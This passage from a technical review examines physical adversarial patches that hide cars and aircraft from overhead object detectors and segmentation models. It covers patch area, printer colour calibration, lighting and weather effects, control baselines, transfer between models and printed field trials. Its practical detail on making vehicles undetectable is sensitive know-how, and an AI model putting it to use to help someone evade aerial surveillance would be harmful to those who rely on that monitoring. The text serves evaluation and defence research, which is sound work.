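These numbers do not apply to printed patches, because the program computes new changes for every image and limits them to 10 of 255 brightness levels, which would be very hard to reproduce in print. The study's findings on crowded scenes are more useful. Sun and colleagues observed that an older attack, designed for ordinary photographs, hid fewer targets as the targets became more densely packed.

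A patch can sometimes affect the detection of objects elsewhere in the image. Adhikari and colleagues cite one by Lee and Kolter that blocked YOLOv3's detections without overlapping the objects. But when software cuts a large image into tiles, the detector processes each tile separately, so a patch can only affect detections in the tiles where it appears. With the tiling that Ding and colleagues used, an image 4,000 pixels square becomes 25 tiles, and a small patch can appear in at most four of them.

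Giving every target its own patch avoids this limit but multiplies the work. Patches on the ground can interfere with each other where vehicles stand close together, so Woo and Lee left a car park out of their digital tests. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) uses several small patches and adapts their positions to the image, but this gives an attacker more pieces to install.

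### Area, alignment and movement

Some placements need much more material than others. The table applies the sizes from the aircraft studies to a fighter with a square bounding box 10 m wide and an airliner with one 60 m wide.

| Placement | Fighter | Airliner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the aircraft, a tenth of the box's width and height | 1 m² | 36 m² |
| On or beside the aircraft, a fifth of the box's width and height | 4 m² | 144 m² |
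| Background filling the box | 100 m² | 3,600 m² |

A background for the airliner would cover about half a football pitch, would have to stay flat, clean and in place outdoors, and would be conspicuous to anyone looking at the image. However, the attacker could prepare the ground before the aircraft arrives and would not have to fix anything to a curved or delicate surface. For a car, the difference in material is much smaller. The three strips in Woo and Lee's comparison have less than twice the area of the roof patch.

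Patches on the ground also depend more on alignment. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors, changes of viewpoint and partial obstruction can alter the relationship between a vehicle and the pattern around it. Part of this is simple geometry. An object of height $H$ hides a strip of ground behind it that is

$$b = H\tan\theta$$

wide, where $\theta$ is the nadir angle. If a car has vertical sides 1 m high, it completely hides a 20 cm strip lying against its far side once the camera is about 11 degrees from overhead. The roof patch would still have about 94% of its overhead pixels at that angle. A large background loses a smaller share of its area, but a wing 3 m above the ground appears 3 m out of place against the pattern at 45 degrees. Lian and colleagues did not measure how far an aircraft can be from its intended position before the attack fails.

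When the target moves, a patch on it has an advantage over a background pattern. A roof patch travels with the car and stays in the same place on the bodywork, though its angle and lighting change. A car driving at 30 km/h leaves a set of 3.2 m strips behind in about a second, and is then visible without any pattern around it. Background patterns are therefore more plausible for parked aircraft, stored vehicles and fixed equipment. Even for these targets, an evaluator should test images from before the target arrives and after it leaves, because a detection in any of them could reveal what the background was meant to hide.

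## Printing, light and weather

A digital test gives the model the exact colours in the attacker's file, but in a physical attack the ink, material, sunlight, air and camera change those colours before the image reaches the model. In a ground-level example from *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), researchers printed a patch on standard paper and photographed it in normal daylight with nothing in the way. The photograph had duller colours and softer edges than the file.

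### From the file to the camera

A printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours on a given material. When a file contains a colour outside that range, the printing software substitutes one at the edge of the range. Two different bright greens in the file can then print as the same green, which removes any contrast the optimiser had created between them.

Outdoors, a simple model gives the brightness that reaches the camera in one colour channel:

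$$I = t\,(rE + g) + (1 - t)A$$

The printed surface reflects a share $r$ of the light $E$ falling on it and adds glare $g$. The air lets a share $t$ of this light through to the camera and adds haze of brightness $A$. For two neighbouring colours under the same conditions, glare and haze cancel out of the difference:

$$I_1 - I_2 = tE\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

Glare and haze make every colour paler, but the contrast within the pattern depends on the inks, the amount of light and the clarity of the air. If $V$ is the visibility, meaning the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, then at distance $d$

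$$t = 0.02^{\,d/V}$$

A drone 60 m overhead receives 98% of the contrast when visibility is 10 km, 79% in thin fog with visibility of 1 km, and 31% in dense fog with visibility of 200 m. At 60 degrees off nadir, the path is twice as long and the figure for thin fog drops to 63%. Haze matters more for a satellite, whose view passes through the whole atmosphere, but ground-level visibility can't be used directly in this formula because haze thins with height.

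Bad weather also makes the car harder to detect. In digital tests by Woo and Lee, simulated weather lowered a detector's mean average precision from 56.2% to 34.2% with no patch in the scene. An evaluator therefore needs images of the unpatched object in the same weather to separate the patch's effect from the weather's.

The camera then sets the exposure, corrects for the colour of the light, and usually reduces noise, sharpens and compresses the image. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) points out that researchers designing earlier physical attacks assumed the lens, sensor and image processing would preserve the pattern. The paper's attacks exploit slight differences in how cameras process images to target specific types of camera. A patch that works through one camera may therefore fail through another, so a test should use the target system's camera and settings.

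### What the non-printability score leaves out

Most of the aerial studies account for ink by using the non-printability score, which depends on a list of printable colours. Sharif and colleagues devised the score in 2016 for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes the list as the colours of "a common printer", and *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), which covers remote sensing, refers to "a standard printer". Du and colleagues took their list from Thys and colleagues.

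A generic list of printable colours can be wrong for the printer in use. If the list includes a vivid green that the attacker's printer turns olive, a patch made entirely of that green gets a perfect score of zero but still prints in the wrong colour.

The score is also only a penalty. Du and colleagues and Woo and Lee both weighted it at 0.01, so the optimised patch can still contain some unprintable colours if they lower the detection score enough. Woo and Lee kept this weight fixed and left its interaction with the smoothness term to future work, so their experiments don't show how much the score helps.

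### Measuring a real printer

Shrestha and colleagues measured their printer's colour errors by printing a chart of 216 colours spaced evenly through the RGB range, scanning it, straightening the scan using markers at the corners, and comparing each printed colour with the one they had requested.

They measured the error with CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula designed to match human vision. A difference of about 1 is just visible. The median error was 14.4, and 5% of the colours were off by more than about 25. Mean chroma, a measure of how far colours are from grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. These figures apply to one printer and one material, and they include any error the scanner added. They also reflect differences a person would see, which may not be the ones that most affect a neural network.

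The next step was to build the measured colours into the optimisation. The simplest penalty would be the distance from each pixel to its nearest ink, but that pulls the pixel towards a single ink and ignores one that is almost as close. Shrestha and colleagues used a soft minimum, averaged over the patch and divided by a constant:

$$-\beta \log \sum_k e^{-\Delta_k/\beta}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the colour difference between the pixel and ink $k$, and $\beta$ is 0.25. If two inks are 2.0 and 2.1 from the pixel, the nearer one has about 60% of the pull and the other about 40%. If they are 2 and 4 away, the nearer one has almost all of it. A further step moves the patch's colours onto the palette.

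### Does a printable palette weaken the attack?

To isolate the effect of the ink, Shrestha and colleagues optimised two versions of their 2 m roof decal with 17 identical settings. The first drew its colours from an even grid of RGB values, and the second drew them from the measured set. The median distance from a patch colour to the nearest printable colour was 8.0 in the first version and zero in the second.

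They optimised each version three times from different random starting points and tested all six patches on their computer-rendered aerial scenes. The table gives the mean attack success rates. A difference counts as clear if all three runs with one palette had higher success rates than all three with the other.

| Model | RGB grid | Measured colours | Clear difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
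| DeepLabv3-R101 | 65.5% | 77.5% | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 18.7% | 21.3% | No |
| SegFormer-B0 | 10.6% | 14.7% | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 5.0% | 6.0% | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.7% | 3.5% | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.2% | 1.7% | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a parked car" | 53.6% | 41.4% | Yes |
| RetinaNet | 5.4% | 5.1% | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.4% | 2.7% | Marginal |
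| FCOS | 6.6% | 5.6% | Yes |
| YOLOv8n | 6.2% | 4.4% | Yes |

Restricting the colours to printable ones can help or hurt an attack, depending on the model. The printable palette raised success on three of the first six models, which are closed-set segmentation models that choose from a fixed list of classes. It lowered success on the text-prompted model CLIPSeg and on two of the four detectors.

With only three runs per palette, a clear difference in either direction would appear by chance in one comparison out of ten, even if the palettes were equally good. In the first run, the measured palette did better on all six closed-set segmentation models, but the repeats supported that result for only three of them.

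Some of the clear differences are too small to matter in practice, such as the half-point difference on SegFormer-B2. The largest gain was on DeepLabv3-R101, but that model found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean images, so the result covers a small part of the test set.

These were digital tests, so the RGB-grid decal kept colours that the printer could not have reproduced. Printing it would change those colours, and the experiment does not measure how much this would lower the decal's success rate. It does show that an attacker can design a patch within a real printer's limits without necessarily making it weaker.

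### Which colours matter

Shrestha and colleagues first suspected that the printable palette helped because it was duller and simpler, so the optimiser relied less on fine detail that the camera would lose. To test this, they tried eleven more patches against SegFormer-B0, changing only the palette.

Saturation did not explain the result. With eight colours in each palette, success was 15.1% at the measured saturation, 14.6% at about 1.5 times that level and 14.2% at nearly twice that level. It fell to 10.3% only at half the measured level. The number of colours did not explain the result either. Palettes of 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 colours gave success rates of 11.0%, 11.9%, 15.1%, 10.7% and 12.6%.

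The choice of hues had a larger effect. Shrestha and colleagues gave each of the eight measured colours a random hue while trying to keep its lightness and saturation. Three palettes made this way gave 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%, while repeated runs with the same palette had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

Each palette had only one run, so differences of less than about 4 points could be chance. The 3.5% result is well outside that range, but nobody yet knows why some sets of hues work better than others. In an evaluation, a patch printed on one machine is therefore a poor substitute for the same file printed on another, even if both prints look equally colourful.

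### Printable patterns that also look ordinary

The full method limits the decal's ink, blurs fine detail, smooths the pattern and keeps it close to an ordinary cargo marking. Shrestha and colleagues tested a 1.2 m patch with and without these limits. With the limits, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%, and the number of values the optimiser could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378.

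The limits weakened larger patches less. Seen from nearly overhead, a 2 m patch hid the vehicle in 55.5% of cases without the limits and 22.3% with them, even though the restricted patch was optimised for twice as many steps. The success rate of an unrestricted digital patch is therefore a poor guide to how well a decal would work if someone had to print it and pass it off as a normal marking.

In *Rust-Style Patch*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made patches that look like rust. They used style transfer, which redraws an image with the texture of another, and limited the patch to the regions that most influenced the detector. On MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the patches hid 95.7% of targets when they covered 13.5% of the area and 7.7% of targets when they covered 6%. On NWPU VHR-10, a dataset of overhead images, they hid 78.2%.

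In the rust study's physical experiments, patches optimised for physical conditions succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for patches optimised without this preparation. Outdoors, success was 65.3%. These experiments used everyday objects, so the study's only evidence from overhead images is digital.

Looking natural and being printable are separate requirements for a patch because, as Shrestha and colleagues point out, the first depends on how people perceive the patch and the second on what a printer can do. A patch that looks exactly like rust on screen can still print in the wrong shade of brown.

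### Matching the patch to the light

Software that pastes a patch into a photograph usually keeps the patch's own colours, apart from small random changes. Du and colleagues, for example, varied brightness by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and contrast by up to 20%. In a photograph taken at dusk, a pasted white square can be far brighter than anything around it. A matt white print could not be that bright, because it only reflects the light that falls on it. Optimisation may therefore produce a patch that depends on brightness no print could provide.

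In *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch digital-to-physical visual inconsistency. They argue that it can push the whole optimisation in the wrong direction and that random colour changes and printability penalties do not address it.

Chen and colleagues adjust the pasted patch to the light in each image before the detector processes it. They use a neural network for harmonisation, which means recolouring an inserted object so that it looks like part of the scene. They used colour lookup tables, which replace each colour in an image with another, to train the network on DOTA images without labelling examples by hand. Each optimisation step then works on a patch that appears to share the scene's lighting.

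To test the method, they built six 3D scenes in Blender, a graphics program. They rendered clean images under varied conditions, optimised a patch on those images, added it to the 3D scene as a surface and rendered the scene again. The renderer therefore determines how the finished patch looks, rather than the harmonisation network. They used four detectors designed for aerial images and report that the experiments support the method.

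Rendering lets researchers change the light while keeping everything else fixed, which is hard to do outdoors. But the rendered surface takes its colours straight from the file, so the test leaves out the ink errors that Shrestha and colleagues measured. The two approaches deal with different stages, printing and lighting, and an attacker could combine them.

In the decal study, time of day mattered less than altitude or angle. Success against SegFormer-B0 was 17.4% in simulated morning light, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening, all in clear weather. The images from each time of day may have differed in height and angle, so light may not explain the whole difference.

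### Training with simulated weather

If random rotations prepare a patch for a turning car, random weather should prepare it for fog and rain. Du and colleagues tested this idea with Automold, a program written to add weather to road images. They optimised some patches with weather effects and some without, then measured the average reduction in objectness:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i - \hat{s}_i}{s_i}$$

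where $s_i$ is the score of car $i$ without the patch and $\hat{s}_i$ is its score with the patch.

Weather training made the roof patches weaker by this measure. On the street scene, the average reduction was 0.602 with weather training and 0.712 without. When the test images also had simulated weather, the figures were 0.558 and 0.615. In the car park, they were 0.856 and 0.878 on the original images, and 0.693 and 0.768 in simulated weather. Patches trained with weather were also weaker when measured by average precision. Du and colleagues therefore used only patches made without weather training in their printed trials.

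Woo and Lee repeated the digital comparison on the street scene and also concluded that weather training did not help, but their results are less clear. In the table, a stronger attack has a higher average reduction in objectness and a lower mean average precision.

| Patch | Test images | Objectness reduction, ordinary training | Objectness reduction, weather training | Mean average precision, ordinary training | Mean average precision, weather training |
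| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roof | Original | 72.6% | 53.8% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Roof | Simulated weather | 64.1% | 54.4% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Three strips | Original | 85.5% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Three strips | Simulated weather | 78.0% | 71.8% | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Two strips | Original | 67.4% | 66.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| Two strips | Simulated weather | 62.4% | 59.4% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

In all six rows, ordinary training did better by the first measure and weather training did better by the second. Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent, which is true for the comparison of optimised patches with random ones but not for the comparison of the two kinds of training.

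For example, suppose a detector gives two cars scores of 0.90 and reports anything scoring above 0.50. One patch lowers the scores to 0.05 and 0.60, an average reduction of 64%, but the detector still finds one car. Another patch lowers both scores to 0.40, an average reduction of 56%, and the detector finds neither car.

A patch can also lower average precision without lowering the score of the box on the car, either by creating false detections that rank above the real cars or by shifting a box so far that it no longer counts as a match. If a patch instead halved every score in the test, objectness would fall by 50%, but average precision over all thresholds would not change because the ranking would stay the same. The published figures don't show which of these effects caused the disagreement.

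Chance may also play a part, because the six rows involve only three pairs of patches, each tested on both kinds of image. If weather training had no effect, all three pairs would still differ in the same direction one time in four. Neither paper reports repeating the optimisation from different starting points. An evaluator should treat the value of weather training as unsettled and count how many cars the system misses at its own detection threshold.

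### How realistic the weather was

Even a consistent result would apply only to this kind of simulated weather. In Woo and Lee's version, the program pastes in the patch, then applies one of seven options to the whole image: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. Darkening can make an image almost black. Snow brightens the darker pixels, while rain adds grey streaks, blurs the image and cuts its lightness by 30%. Fog adds overlapping translucent white circles.

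Some of these effects suit a road camera better than an overhead one. Raindrops fall away from a camera pointing straight down, so they should not leave long parallel streaks. Fog of even density would also cover the scene fairly evenly, because the ground is all at about the same distance from the camera.

Woo and Lee suggest that such strong changes partly hide the patch and give the optimiser inconsistent directions from one step to the next. Du and colleagues found that their weather-trained patches came out dimmer, as if the optimisation had adapted to the altered brightness. Neither study covers moving shadows from trees and buildings, which Woo and Lee call an important gap.

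A more physically realistic simulation may give different results. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection via Physics-Driven Rendering* simulates atmospheric scattering, indirect light and reflections from the vehicle's surface during training. The paper reports that detectors not used in training had 18.4% lower average precision against its camouflage than against older methods. That figure reflects the complete method, including training at several distances, so it is only weak evidence that simulating weather more accurately improves a patch.

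### How smooth the pattern should be

The total variation term smooths the pattern, which is supposed to help it survive printing and photography. Woo and Lee varied the term's weight for the three strips around a car, using weather training throughout. With a weight of 0, the strips reduced objectness by 33%. The reduction was 81% at a weight of 1 and 79% at 2.5, the value used in their main experiments. It fell to 73% at 5.5, 54% at 20 and 47% at 40. In simulated weather, the best weight was 2.5, with a reduction of 72%.

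The drop at high weights occurs because heavy smoothing removes the pattern. The poor result at zero is more surprising, because nothing in this test was printed. Resolution may be one reason. Each cell of the digital strip represents 8 mm of paper, and the software shrinks the whole image to 256 pixels square before detection, so unsmoothed speckle may largely average out.

Woo and Lee measured the sweep only by objectness reduction, which conflicted with average precision in their weather comparison. Other researchers also can't simply copy the best weight, because the weight's effect depends on the patch size and on how the program scales the term.

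At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour, yet they still reduced objectness by 47%, compared with 21% for strips with a random pattern. Much of the effect may therefore come from placing a suitably coloured strip next to the car. A random pattern does not adequately control for this, so an evaluator should also test plain strips in the patch's average colour.

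## Separating the pattern's effect from that of any object on the roof

A raw success rate includes vehicles that the model would have missed with any object of that size on the roof. To separate those misses, an evaluator runs the model on three versions of each image: clean, with the patch, and with an unoptimised control of the same size.

If $A$ is the set of objects that the model finds in the clean images, then

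$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} m_i, \qquad \mathrm{net} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{patch}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{control}}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the model misses object $i$ in the altered image and 0 if it still finds it.

Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 cars in clean images. It misses 18 of those 60 when they carry the patch and 9 when they carry a plain sheet. The raw rate is 30%, the control rate is 15% and the net effect is 15 points. Counting every undetected car in the patched images would give 58%, but that includes the 40 cars the detector had already missed in the clean images.

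When Shrestha and colleagues gave the text-prompted model CLIPSeg the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", it found nothing in the clean images, so the patch's success rate was undefined. Recording it as zero would have made the model look immune to the patch.

### Small effects on four detectors

Shrestha and colleagues used the decal's starting design, an ordinary cargo marking, as their control. The table shows one optimisation run for each palette, tested on the computer-rendered aerial scenes. Net values are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

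| Detector | Missed with control | Missed with RGB-grid decal | Net | Missed with printable decal | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.3% | 1.9 | 5.1% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.1 | 2.9% | 1.8 |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.8% | 1.9 | 5.3% | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 4.1% | 0.5 |

After subtracting the control's miss rate, no decal raised a detector's miss rate by more than 2.6 percentage points. RetinaNet found the vehicle in 2,286 clean views and missed it in 121 of them when the RGB-grid decal was added. At the control rate it would have missed about 78, so optimising the pattern added only about 43 misses. FCOS missed barely more vehicles with the printable decal than with the cargo marking.

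Shrestha and colleagues estimate that having any object on the roof, whatever its pattern, accounts for between half and nine tenths of the raw rates. Their own results for Faster R-CNN show that the lower end is closer to a third.

Whether a vehicle counts as detected also depends on the confidence threshold, which the study set at 0.50. In three examples where RetinaNet lost the vehicle, its confidence had fallen from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, so a threshold of 0.40 would have kept all three detections.

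### Large effects with large controls

The YOLOv3 detector that Du and colleagues attacked was much more vulnerable, but random patterns also had a large effect on it. The table gives the average reduction in objectness in their digital tests, without simulated weather.

| Scene and placement | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street, on the roof | 29.0% | 71.2% | 42.2 |
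| Car park, on the roof | 51.3% | 87.8% | 36.5 |
| Street, strips around the car | 22.0% | 81.4% | 59.4 |

The roof patch had better raw figures in the car park than in the street, but after subtracting the control, it did better in the street. In simulated weather, it did better in the car park even after this subtraction, because the random pattern's effect there fell to 29.4% while the optimised pattern still reduced objectness by 76.8%. An evaluator therefore needs a new control for each scene and each kind of weather. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern, so their outdoor trial has no such control.

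The share of the effect that a control reproduces also depends on the measure. In Woo and Lee's street tests, a random roof pattern produced 40% of the optimised pattern's reduction in objectness but 72% of its reduction in mean average precision. A paper that reported only mean average precision, without a control, would attribute to the optimised pattern a drop that came mostly from having something on the roof.

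### Why DeepLabv3's net covers only some of the vehicles

The printable decal had larger effects on some segmentation models. The next table uses the same optimisation run as the detector results. Its last column shows the extra misses as a share of all 2,534 test views, calculated by multiplying the net by the share of views in which the model found the clean vehicle.

| Model | Vehicle found in clean view | Missed with decal | Missed with control | Net in points | Extra misses, share of all views |
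| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 27% | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 | 16% |
| FCN-R50 | 85% to 88% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1 | 15% to 16% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 71% | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 | 9% |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 82% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8 | 4% |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 74% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.6 | 3% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 85% to 88% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7 | 1.5% |

With nothing on the roof, DeepLabv3 found the vehicle in only 678 views and missed it in 1,856. Its net of 59.6 points is more than three times FCN-R50's, but the decal caused about the same number of extra misses on both models.

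The 678 views are also unlikely to be typical. A model that detects these vehicles poorly may have only just reached the required overlap in many of the views that count, so a small change to its output could make it miss the vehicle. An evaluator could compare two models more fairly by using only the views in which both found the clean vehicle.

### A different control can change the answer

The decal hid the vehicle from SegFormer-B0 in 12.7% of cases, but Shrestha and colleagues found that a plain grey square of the same size hid it in 8.2%, a difference of 4.5 points. The cargo marking had almost no effect, so comparing the decal only with that marking would suggest that nearly all of the 12.7% came from optimisation. The 12.7% is from the weakest of three runs with the printable palette. Their average of 14.7% would put the decal 6.5 points above the grey square.

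The two controls probably differ because a cargo marking can look like part of a vehicle. SegFormer-B0 tended to outline the box truck's large blank roof poorly. On that truck, the marking improved the overlap between the predicted and true shapes in 98% of cases, by an average of 0.153. The grey square improved it in 96% of cases, but only by 0.085. A control that helps the model find the vehicle makes the optimised pattern look more effective by comparison.

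Subtracting the cargo marking's rate measures the effect of optimising that design. Someone assessing a threat needs to know instead whether the pattern hides a vehicle better than a cheap sheet would. To find out, an evaluator should test several plain and patterned sheets and subtract the rate for the most effective one.

### The cost of working on every vehicle

Papers on patches often illustrate an attack with a picture in which most of the vehicle disappears from the model's output. This is more impressive if the pattern had to work on many other pictures than if it was made for that one.

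Shrestha and colleagues compared the two cases on 24 views from directly overhead, all showing vehicles that SegFormer-B0 had found in the clean image. They tested separate 2 m patches, each fitted to one image, against universal patches optimised over 855 training views. In the table, removed pixels are those the model no longer labels as vehicle.

| Patch | Vehicles hidden | Vehicle pixels removed under the patch | Vehicle pixels removed elsewhere |
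| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal, printable | 41.7% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, unrestricted | 58.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Fitted to one image, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Fitted to one image, unrestricted | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

When a single printable pattern had to work on every vehicle, its effect outside its own area fell from 26.2% to 3.0%. The printing limits also reduced this effect, but by less.

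The universal patches were weak even on the vehicles used to train them. In a shorter run, an unrestricted universal patch removed only 3.3% of vehicle pixels outside its area on its training images, compared with 2.2% on new vehicles. A decal trained with a loss that counted only pixels outside the patch hid 1.9% of vehicles, while one trained with the usual loss hid 14.7% in the same test.

A pattern fitted to one image can exploit the exact position of every pixel, and those positions change with the vehicle, height and angle. An attacker who prints a patch in advance doesn't know what image the camera will take, so the fitted results are an upper limit on what a realistic attack could achieve. If the attacker had to cover only one vehicle and a narrow range of views, the result might fall in between, but the study did not test this. It also used only two pickups and one model for its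 24 views.

Because a universal patch acts mostly on the area it covers, its effect can resemble that of a plain sheet. Shrestha and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that support a model's answer, to test whether the decal instead draws the model's response away from the vehicle, as Brown and colleagues proposed for their toaster sticker. Support for the vehicle class faded under the decal, which held at most 6% of the total. If the decal had drawn the response to itself, the map should have been brightest there. This evidence covers only segmentation models, because the detectors' maps did not line up with the vehicles.

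### White-box attacks and transfer

Shrestha and colleagues optimised the printable decal with full (white-box) access to SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet, then tested it unchanged on the other models. Its net effect was 12.7 points on SegFormer-B0 and 1.7 points on RetinaNet. The effect was larger on DeepLabv3 and FCN-R50, but almost zero on SegFormer-B2, a larger version of SegFormer-B0. A decal can therefore affect other models more than those it was optimised against, and it may not transfer even between models that share a design.

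The CLIPSeg results show how omitting a control can exaggerate a patch's transfer to an unfamiliar kind of model. With the prompt "a car", CLIPSeg missed 43.3% of the vehicles it had found in clean images. The cargo marking alone made it miss 32.6%, so the net effect of the pattern was 10.6 points. With "a parked car", the raw miss rate was 42.1% and the control rate 37.0%, a net effect of 5.1 points. Adding "parked" to the prompt halved the pattern's apparent effect but hardly changed the raw rate.

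Transfer can still be large. In one black-box test in the aerial benchmark by Lian and colleagues, average precision fell by 85.48%, but this is the largest such drop they report, so it is a poor guide to typical transfer.

Failed white-box attacks need checking too. Shrestha and colleagues attacked two models that share a decoder, UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T and UPerNet-Swin-T. The first Swin patch hid 0.5% of vehicles, compared with 0.3% for the control. The optimisation had gone wrong, with its loss rising by 8% instead of falling, so this result isn't evidence that Swin's design makes it immune.

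One likely cause was the loss function. A segmentation model computes a score $z$ for each pixel and converts it to a probability $p$. The loss used $p$, so the gradient reaching the score contained the factor

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

This factor is close to zero when the model is confident. For a typical vehicle pixel outside the decal, $z$ was 4.6 on SegFormer-B0, which gives a factor of about 0.01. On Swin it was 8.2, which gives about 0.0003, so those pixels had almost no influence on the optimiser.

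Shrestha and colleagues switched to a loss based on $z$ and changed how the program represented ink choices. The Swin patch's net rose from 0.2 to 5.6 points, and the ConvNeXt patch's from 11.5 to 15.2. Because they made both changes together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Each model was more vulnerable to its own patch than to the other's, which had a net of 3.2 points on Swin and 6.0 on ConvNeXt. Swin still looks harder to attack, but there was only one run per model.

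### The case for simulation

A net rate isolates the pattern's effect only if the patch and the control appear under the same conditions. Outdoors, the sun moves and a drone never returns to exactly the same position, so a difference in shadow or angle can be mistaken for an effect of the pattern. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, argue that simulation is the practical way to remove these differences. They use the driving simulator CARLA to render the same scenes with a clean object, a random texture and each adversarial pattern, keeping the weather, light and camera position the same.

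The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, with 7,200 images for each attack in the main tests. A random texture alone lowered Faster R-CNN's recall, the share of vehicles it found, from 84.6% in clean images to 47.9%. Five of the eight optimised patterns hid fewer vehicles than the random texture did. The pattern from *ACTIVE* was the strongest, lowering recall to 26.8%. On YOLOv8, recall was 97.5% in clean images, 91.9% with the random texture and 90.3% with the *ACTIVE* pattern, so the optimised pattern lowered recall by only 1.6 points more than the random texture did.

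Lian and colleagues calculate attack success differently, as

$$1 - \frac{M_{\mathrm{attack}}}{M_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

where $M$ is a measure such as recall. This lets newly found objects cancel out lost ones. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 cars, loses 20 of them when the patterns are added, and finds 10 that it had missed before. The formula gives 12.5%, while counting only the 80 original finds gives 25%. The result can even be negative, as it often was for patterns meant to hide people.

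Attacks generally did worse in the benchmark than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and a wider range of conditions. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant views, several attacks became more effective. Matching the conditions makes a comparison fair, but the success rate still depends on the conditions researchers choose.

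Simulation also leaves out much of what can weaken a physical patch. *PADetBench* puts the digital pattern directly onto a 3D model, so no printer changes its colours and no real camera processes the image. It also spreads patches designed for one side of an object over the whole surface, so its results do not describe a small sheet on a roof. GeoPatchCity is closer to the aerial case, but it adds its decals in software and lacks motion blur and bad weather.

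Rendering more views doesn't make up for having few vehicles. All 2,534 test views in GeoPatchCity show one of three vehicles, so Shrestha and colleagues estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing three vehicles at random, with repeats allowed. The chance of drawing the same vehicle three times is

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

A 95% interval can therefore exclude zero only if the effect appears on all three vehicles. The simulation is good for comparing a decal with a control on identical views, but much less useful for predicting how either would perform on a fourth vehicle.

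### Reading a reported success rate

- Check that the rate counts only objects the model found in clean images, and what share of all the objects those were.
- Look for a control of the same size, in the same place and under the same conditions. If a plain sheet and an unoptimised design give different rates, subtract the higher one.
- Find out what counted as a miss, and whether the detection threshold matches the one in the system under assessment.
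- Separate results for one pattern used on many images from results for patterns fitted to individual images.
- Note whether the attacker had access to the tested model. If a white-box attack failed, check that its loss fell during optimisation.
- Count the different vehicles and optimisation runs as well as the images.
- Check whether a camera photographed a printed patch or software added it.

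## Trials with printed patterns

Du and colleagues were among the first to print patches for cars and film them from above. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and a car park of about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 m. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on COWC images and then optimised separate patches for each site, using 780 photographs of the street and 500 of the car park. These photographs therefore already showed the road surface, light and camera position in which the printed patches would be tested.

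The researchers printed the patterns on coated paper, fitted them to three cars of their own (grey, white and blue) and filmed at 25 frames per second. The street videos have 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without, and the car park videos have 1,084 with and 1,042 without. The evidence comes from only three cars and just under five minutes of video.

The table gives the objectness score ratio for each car, where a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

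| Site | Car | Patch | Light | Car moving? | Objectness score ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Both | Yes | 0.343 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | No | 0.251 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Shade | No | 0.255 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Strips | Sun | No | 0.429 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Both | Yes | 0.286 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun | No | 0.285 |
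| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Shade | No | 0.197 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Strips | Sun | No | 0.748 |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | No | 0.509 |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof | Shade | No | 0.208 |
| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof | Sun | No | 0.746 |

Du and colleagues report score reductions of 25% to 85%, though the largest in the table is 80%. Some of these reductions would not hide the car. Cars without a patch score about 0.9 in the example pictures. A ratio of 0.251 would lower that score to 0.23, well below the detection threshold of 0.5, but the score would still be 0.67 with a ratio of 0.746, so the detector would usually still report the white car in the car park.

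For this reason they also calculated a normalised detection rate,

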